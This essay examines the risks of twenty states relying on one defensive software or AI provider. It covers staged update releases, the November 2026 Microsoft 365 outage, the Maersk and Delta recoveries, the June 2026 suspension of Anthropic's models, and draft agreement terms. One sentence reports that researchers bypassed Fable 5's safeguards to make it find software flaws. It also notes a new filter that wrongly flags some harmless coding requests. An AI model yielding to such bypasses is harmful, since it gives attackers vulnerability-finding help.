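The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights for more than four hours on 13 November after a flood of messages overwhelmed its network. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from a copper line to fibre. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris had done this kind of work thousands of times without such trouble.

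JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its failure on 16 November, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. An FBI official traced the failure to software the bank had released earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. This comes closest to what Warner suspected, but the release may not have been a security patch.

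The National Security Agency also had trouble with a classified network that week. Anne Neuberger, who once led its cybersecurity directorate, suspected that several patches applied together had caused the problem. The agency attributed the problem to scheduled routine maintenance.

Clayton and Warner could both be right, because failures with separate causes can result from the same pressure to change systems quickly. To test that, investigators would need to know whether outages became more frequent as the number of patches grew, and they cannot tell this from a handful of failures in one week.

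### The defect that passed through every ring

Microsoft's failure is the best documented of these, and staged release did not prevent it. The cause was a fix for the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft 365. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, wrote that the fix "went through safe deployment" over several weeks from July, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). It then ran worldwide for more than three months without a problem before it caused the failure.

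The fix contained a bug that, under certain loads, made tasks queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The bug was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they mostly used weaker machines and different traffic.

On 12 November the load rose for several reasons at once. Fifteen hours before the failure, Microsoft's systems had moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and North America was at its daily peak.

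A few failures can then spread. Suppose 100 servers can each carry one unit of traffic, 14 are out of service, and there are 75 units to carry. The other 86 servers run at 87 percent of capacity. If ten of them fail and their traffic moves to the rest, the load rises to 99 percent. Two more failures overload every remaining server.

More than 80 percent of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's final incident report, gives that figure for North America only. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but they did not work because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue".

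The email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and people in more than 70 countries reported problems, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some British hospitals cancelled operations or went back to paper records, and Japanese government employees had trouble with a system they use for daily work.

In November 2026, Microsoft's engineers could not quickly return to the previous version, the usual remedy, because the faulty change was months old and they first had to find it. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, according to internal memos obtained by Reuters and reported in The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). The usual remedy had worked in March 2025, when Microsoft reversed a "problematic code change" and ended an Outlook outage about three and a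 half hours after the first complaints, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Outage*.

Fifteen hours after the outage began, Microsoft had reversed the change on part of the gateway. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and reconnect it. Microsoft had released the faulty fix over several weeks, but to save time it had to release the repair in much larger steps, in some cases to more than half of a region's servers at once.

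Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity into separate parts and change where Teams traffic goes after a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The memos also describe separating traffic by region. Working barriers between regions might have kept the overload in North America, but every region would still have had the bug and could have failed at its own busiest hour. A region that can't send traffic elsewhere also needs more spare servers of its own.

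### Two targets of one hour

The memos set two targets that press accounts have sometimes merged. One is to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. The other is for the most urgent security problems. Jason Henderson, who heads the Microsoft 365 core division, wants his teams to get "from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour". He acknowledged that they cannot do this yet, since a recent urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every system.

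Henderson's one-hour target leaves little time for a staged release. If engineers need 40 minutes to write and test a fix, they have 20 minutes to release it in stages. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw a file that crashed machines immediately, so a release that reached everyone in an hour would have finished before the company withdrew the file. To contain a bad update, an automatic stop would have to work within minutes.

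His memo concerns services on Microsoft's own servers, where engineers can normally reverse a mistake centrally. The same speed would be riskier for a product installed in the twenty states, because a crashed machine may not be able to receive the correction.

### How long the other states should wait

Suppose that 1 update in 10,000 is disabling, that the first ring always reveals the fault and that everyone else waits four hours. For each update, waiting removes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the other states are disabled. In return, they spend four hours without the update. Let q be the hourly chance of an attack that the update would have stopped, and suppose that such an attack would cost as much as a disabling update. Waiting pays when

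4q < 1/10,000

which means when q is below 1 in 40,000. At exactly that rate, states that never installed the update would suffer one such attack about every four and a half years. A detection rule for an uncommon virus probably meets this condition.

The general condition is

q < prD / (TA)

where p is the chance that an update is disabling, r is the share of such faults that the first ring reveals, T is the wait in hours, D is the damage from a disabling update and A is the damage from an attack. If the attack destroys data and does ten times as much damage as the update would, the threshold falls to 1 in 400,000. If the attack would hit only one of the twenty states, while the bad update would disable them all, and the damage is proportional to the number of states, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,000.

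An emergency fix closes a flaw that attackers are already using. Suppose the chance of an attack as damaging as a disabling update is 1 in 1,000 per hour. Waiting four hours then adds a 0.4 percent chance of such an attack to avoid a 0.01 percent chance of a disabling update. At these odds, the longest worthwhile wait is six minutes.

But engineers make more mistakes when they write a fix in a hurry. If 1 emergency fix in 100 is disabling, a wait of up to ten hours is worthwhile, which again includes the four-hour wait. A provider therefore needs to know how often its own emergency fixes are disabling before it decides to skip the release rings.

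These figures treat four hours as a fixed wait that reveals every fault. In practice, faults that appear in the first ring tend to do so early, and each additional hour reveals fewer. If a fault takes an average of τ hours to appear, with an equal chance of appearing in each hour that it has not yet done so, and the two kinds of damage are equal, the best waiting time is

t = τ ln(p / (qτ))

or zero if this is negative. Let τ be one hour. For a routine update with p at 1 in 10,000 and q at one in a million, the best wait is 4.6 hours. For the hurried emergency fix, with p at 1 in 100 and q at 1 in 1,000, it is 2.3 hours. If the emergency fix were as reliable as a routine update, the provider should send it to everyone at once.

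The tool that delivers updates may also fail while an organisation is waiting to install one. In November 2026 the Microsoft outage intermittently affected Intune, which organisations use to manage and update their devices. Splashtop's *Microsoft outage and Intune check-in delays* (2026) points out that two days earlier Microsoft had released a fix for an Outlook flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Splashtop sells device management software, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. Still, a ministry that had planned to send out the fix through Intune after two days might not have been able to do so on time.

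### Faults that the rings miss

Waiting in rings is useful only against faults that appear while the provider is watching.

| Fault | Does staging catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate crash | Usually | The first ring shows it, if it contains the same kinds of machine as the later ones and the release stops in time |
| Defect that appears only under load months later | No | Every ring looks healthy until the load rises, as with Microsoft's gateway fix |
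| Silent loss of detection | Rarely | Machines run normally, so only test attacks or a comparison with the old version would reveal it |
| Malicious code that waits | No, if it waits longer than the release takes | SolarWinds' backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks |

A provider could stretch the release to a month to outlast a two-week delay, but an attacker can easily set a longer delay. More realistic tests would help more than longer waits against defects that appear under load. The provider could test each type of machine at peak traffic with some of the others switched off.

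It could also keep a few machines on an older version for months in case a defect appears late. These machines would lack recent protections and would need a separate network. They could keep essential tasks running while engineers looked for the fault, though they probably could not carry everyone's normal traffic.

### When the rings are states

Companies choose their rings from their own machines and customers. Governments appear to have no public agreement about which state should receive a shared defensive update first, so the twenty states would have to write the rules themselves.

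Staged release would not work if each of the twenty states decided separately to let others go first. If they all set their machines to wait a day, nobody would test the update before they all installed it together, and the delay would leave them exposed to attack for an extra day.

Suppose twenty states receive daily updates, one state always goes first, and 1 update in 10,000 is disabling. The first state has a 3.6 percent chance of being disabled each year, while the other nineteen have almost none if every fault shows up in the first state. If the states take turns going first, each has a chance of about 0.18 percent a year.

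The other nineteen states could instead pay one state to receive updates first. If that state has a 3.6 percent chance each year of receiving a disabling update, and such an update would cost it $100 million, its expected loss is about $3.6 million a year. The others could cover that for about $190,000 each, which would be a bargain because each would face the same 3.6 percent risk without staging. But the first state might accept only because it was poor, and money is an inadequate remedy if patients die.

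Hospitals and emergency services should not be in the first group to receive an update, even in a state that has agreed to go first. But a first group with no medical systems won't reveal a fault that affects only those systems. To catch such a fault, the provider would need to try the update on spare hospital equipment on a test network, running the same software as the real wards.

The first ring could also consist of 1 percent of the machines in every state. This ring would include a wider range of equipment, and an accidentally faulty update would disable few machines in any one state. But a hijacked update would give an intruder a foothold in all twenty states at once, from which a program like NotPetya could spread. Releasing to one state at a time protects better against an intruder, as long as someone notices the attack before the last state installs the update.

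Going first is an advantage with an emergency fix, because the first state is protected while the others remain exposed, and attackers may learn about the flaw from its copy of the patch. There is a precedent for giving some users a head start. CBS News' *NSA identifies "critical vulnerability" in Microsoft Windows 10* reports that in January 2020, after the NSA found a serious flaw in Windows 10, selected government agencies received a classified update about it before Microsoft published the patch.

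A provider's home government might expect similar treatment. If the provider sent routine updates to weaker states first and emergency fixes to its home state first, the weaker states would bear more of the risk from both faulty updates and delayed fixes. A fairer agreement would use one rotating order for both kinds of update, or send emergency fixes to all twenty states at once.

A government can't consent to each update when updates arrive daily. It would have to agree in advance which machines go first, how long the others wait and when it may withdraw. The provider would have to promise to share what it learned from the first machines with all the states. Compensation should come from a fund the states have paid into beforehand rather than from a claim against the provider.

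The first state would also need the others to promise practical help. In the repair-crew example, a single disabled state recovers before its backups run out only if the others lend it crews, so this promise could matter more to the first state than the annual payment.

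## Whether states can keep working without the provider

A bad update that reaches all twenty states is catastrophic only if their essential services can't continue without the defence and nobody can repair the defence in time. That depends largely on how each state has prepared. In July 2024, organisations received the same faulty CrowdStrike file on the same morning, but some recovered within hours while others took most of a week.

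### What a state needs in order to carry on

Whether a product should fail open or fail closed depends on how long the service it protects can be suspended. A DNA manufacturer can hold its orders for two days, so its screening should fail closed. A hospital can't suspend its network that long, so a filter on that network should usually fail open. But an attacker who knows this can crash the filter and then attack, so the hospital also needs a simpler defense behind it, such as a firewall with fixed rules.

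Going back to the last known good version requires a copy that works without the provider. Some products check a licence or fetch settings from the provider's servers when they start, so a stored copy is useless if those servers are down. Safeguards against attackers can also block a legitimate rollback. The Update Framework, for instance, rejects older versions to stop attackers from bringing back known flaws. A provider can get around this by sending out the old contents under a new version number. If the provider is unreachable or compromised, the state can do this itself only if its machines accept updates signed with a key that the state holds and must then guard.

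Staff may also have to remove the product by hand, the way many CrowdStrike customers had to delete its bad file. Security products are designed to resist removal because attackers try to remove them, and some require a code that administrators normally get from the provider's website. A state should keep those codes, and the recovery keys for its encrypted disks, on paper or on a machine that doesn't run the product.

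Skills are harder to store. Suppose a ministry has 40 analysts who can investigate an intrusion without AI. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year and the ministry trains their replacements only on the new AI system, it would have about 14 analysts with that skill after ten years.

People who stay can lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, and security analysts may not lose their skills in the same way. Still, the periods compared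 were only three months long, and the twenty states might rely on their provider for years.

### How Maersk and Delta recovered

Maersk had to rebuild almost its whole network after NotPetya. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said the company's volume fell by only about 20 percent in that time because staff did the work by hand. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), published in Wired, describes employees taking bookings through WhatsApp, personal email accounts and spreadsheets.

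According to Greenberg, Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its domain controllers, the machines that store the list of users and control what each can access. Its roughly 150 domain controllers copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace one that failed, but NotPetya wiped every one that was connected. Administrators called offices around the world and found one intact domain controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data and nobody there had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and gave the disk to a colleague, who took it to the recovery centre in England.

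Maersk's 150 copies were the kind of redundancy that Geer and colleagues considered nearly useless against a shared flaw. A state can deliberately get the protection that Maersk got by accident from the power cut if it keeps a recent copy of such data on a machine with no network connection.

Delta's trouble in 2024 was of another kind, because the CrowdStrike update destroyed nothing. American Airlines and United were close to normal within about three days, but Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days. The companies involved dispute the reason:

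- Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that it relied more heavily than its rivals on Microsoft and CrowdStrike together and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The airline also said that its crew-tracking system could not keep up with the number of changes.
- Microsoft's lawyers replied that Delta had turned down repeated offers of free help, and that it had apparently not modernised its systems as its competitors had. They added that the crew system seemed to run on other companies' technology. Delta answered that it had invested billions of dollars in its systems since 2016.
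- CrowdStrike also said that Delta had declined its help on site. Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead.

Each company would save or gain money if a court accepted its version, so none is neutral. In both accounts, though, the crew-tracking system was the bottleneck. Delta still didn't know where its pilots were as its computers came back, and each new cancellation gave the system more changes to process. A state could similarly have 97 percent of its machines running and still be unable to dispatch ambulances. It is more likely to find such a bottleneck in advance if it deliberately switches the defence off and watches which services stop.

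### The two AI models that disappeared in June 2026

Maersk and Delta had to repair broken machines. In June 2026, by contrast, a defensive AI service became unavailable to all its users at once while their own computers kept running.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted cyber defenders, and Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, was for the general public. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would have to disable both models for all customers. Its other models were unaffected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately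 and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The US government feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Its concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws.

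A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Foreign defenders waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its other partners in the United States and abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access. It is unclear how much of that delay came from the June order.

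The order also cut off part of the US government's own access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two anonymous sources. One said some National Security Agency analysts had learned they would lose the model. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Some private companies still had a preview version to fall back on, including the early testers Dragos and Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

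The evidence of harm is thin. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities but gives no example. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, and dozens of prominent ones warned that American defences might become weaker. Defense One writes only that the change "could disrupt" some of the NSA's work. The most specific claim is from an American legal-technology company that sued the government, alleging "existential" harm to its business (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). None of these accounts identifies an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost the model.

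That is weak evidence that such a loss is harmless, because the two models were only three days old. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic damage because probably no European company had yet built its business around such new models. Users could also fall back on Anthropic's older models. If twenty states had relied on Mythos 5 for five years and let their other tools lapse, 19 days without it would have been a much harder test.

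Unlike a bad update, the shutdown could be reversed only with the government's permission. No machine had crashed, so repair crews, recovery keys and local copies of an earlier file would not have helped. Anthropic's engineers could switch the models back on within a day of getting permission. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department who could restore access, by what criteria and on what timeline, and a foreign ministry is unlikely to have known more than they did.

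When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A state that had connected such a model to its defences would have to test it again before relying on it.

### Twenty states and one pool of specialists

After a bad update, by contrast, the scarce resource is people who understand the product. Suppose each state needs 500 specialist-days of work to recover, and the provider and its partners have 1,000 specialists available each day. One failed state would need half a day of that capacity, but if all twenty failed, the 10,000 specialist-days of work would take ten days.

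The harm done over those ten days depends on how the provider divides its specialists. If it gives each state an equal share, all twenty recover on the tenth day. With three-day backups, the total loss is 140 state-days, as in the repair-crew example. If the provider concentrates on one state at a time, the first recovers after half a day, the second after one day and the twentieth after ten. Six states recover by the time their backups run out, and the other fourteen lose a total of 52.5 state-days.

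No state does worse with a queue than with equal shares, since even the last one finishes on the tenth day. But each government would want to be first, and a rich or powerful one could probably secure that place, so the states need to agree on an order before anything fails. The example assumes that a thousand specialists can work usefully in one country at once, which is doubtful if they have to visit hospitals one by one.

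Doing the essential work first helps even more. If 100 of each state's 500 specialist-days are enough to restore hospitals, power and payments, the specialists can finish that work for all twenty states in two days, before any backup runs out. Each state would have to tell the provider in advance which machines run those services.

Outside help would also run short. Greenberg reports that up to 200 people from the consultancy Deloitte worked at Maersk's recovery centre. If twenty governments each wanted 200, they would need 4,000 in total, and private companies hit by the same update would be trying to hire the same people.

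### What regulators already require of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem, because many banks depend on the same few technology companies. The EU responded with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. The UK's rules for "critical third parties" took effect on 1 January 2025.

| | DORA (EU) | Critical third parties (UK) |
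|---|---|---|
| Who selects the suppliers | The three European financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Status | The authorities named the first 19 in November 2025 | The Treasury had named none by January 2026 |
| What the supplier must do | Answer questions, admit inspectors and respond to recommendations | Meet resilience rules directly, including rules on managing changes, testing and reporting incidents |
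| What the customer must do | Assess its dependence on single suppliers, put set terms in contracts and keep an exit plan for critical functions | Stay responsible for its own resilience |
| What regulators can do | Fine a supplier that withholds information, or make banks stop using it | Give the supplier directions, censure it publicly or restrict its services |

The UK's rules come closer to what the twenty states need, since they cover how a supplier manages changes to its service, but they bind nobody until the Treasury names a supplier. DORA's first list already covers 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not CrowdStrike, Anthropic or OpenAI. Both regimes cover only suppliers to finance, so a company that defended only hospitals and power stations would fall outside them.

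DORA also lets banks keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there. That gives European regulators an office to inspect, but a subsidiary would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the American order covered foreign nationals everywhere. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue more generally that governing a technology differs from controlling the capabilities that make it powerful.

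The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act addresses that gap more directly. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a four-level framework for judging how far AI and cloud systems are under European control, which aims to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public work. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, objects to reading the June order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its defence needs the same fallback whether or not the loss was deliberate.

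### What a sharing agreement could contain

The twenty states have less power over a foreign company than the EU does, but they could write similar duties into a joint agreement with the provider and, ideally, its home government. It could include these terms:

- A state may delay or refuse any update, including detection rules and settings. Delta's lawsuit alleges that it had turned automatic updates off and that CrowdStrike's file arrived anyway. For a hosted model, the provider would have to keep the old version running for a set time, perhaps ninety days, after introducing a new one.
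- Each state holds a last known good version that starts without contacting the provider, together with the means to install it.
- The product gets only the access it needs. It runs outside the kernel where that is possible, and software under the state's control limits how many machines it may disconnect.
- The provider reports a suspected fault or intrusion within an hour, through a channel that doesn't depend on its own product. It also reports government orders that affect the service, unless the law forbids it.
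- Once a year the states practise without the provider. They switch the defence off in part of each network for a day, measure how long essential services last and try out the queue for specialists.
- The provider pays for damage that its own negligence causes, up to an agreed limit well above its fees.

Full liability could bankrupt a smaller provider in the week when the states most needed its engineers. If a disabling update has a 1 percent chance each year and would cost each of 20 states $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year. The provider could recover that by charging each state another $1 million a year, but if the update happened, it would owe $2 billion at once. Limiting the provider's liability, with a common fund for losses above the limit, avoids that.

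Liability for a government's order is harder to arrange. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension and force majeure, which excuses a party when events outside its control stop it from performing. A provider will insist on a force majeure clause, so only the home government can make a useful promise, such as thirty days' notice before it cuts off a state's defence. The government would probably want an exception for emergencies, and it could have called June 2026 an emergency. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios.

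The states also couldn't have foreseen the danger from the existing rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The June order treated such access as an export.

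European researchers disagree about how to make a promise of access reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who doubts that Europe can build competing models. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers instead. Most of the twenty states could do neither alone, though as a group they might buy enough to have bargaining power. A fallback they run themselves, such as an older product or a less capable model on their own machines, is more dependable protection.

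### Would a right to delay leave weak states unpatched?

The first term on the list, a right to delay updates, could do harm. A state with few security staff may postpone updates because nobody has time to review them, and then stay exposed for months to flaws that already have a patch, as those NotPetya exploited did. On this view, automatic updates protect weak states from their own neglect, and a right to delay removes that protection from the states that need it most.

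The danger depends largely on what happens when nobody acts. If updates wait for approval, an overworked ministry falls further behind every day. If they install automatically unless someone objects, and each objection expires after 24 hours, a ministry that neglects them will be at most a day late. To extend the delay, a named official would have to renew the objection and give a reason. The agreement could shorten the limit to an hour or two for fixes to flaws already under attack, since even a few hours' delay can then do more harm than good.

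Few of the twenty states could judge an update in that time. They could jointly pay for a team that tests each update on typical hospital and government machines and can object on behalf of all twenty. The team would itself be a shared point of failure, since a mistaken objection would leave every one of those states unpatched. But the team could only delay an update, and by no more than a day.

A state might still refuse a good update, perhaps because it distrusts the provider's home government. That decision affects its neighbours, because an infection can spread from its networks to theirs. The agreement could let a state refuse if it tells the others which machines lack the update and cuts those machines off from shared networks until it has fixed the flaw another way.
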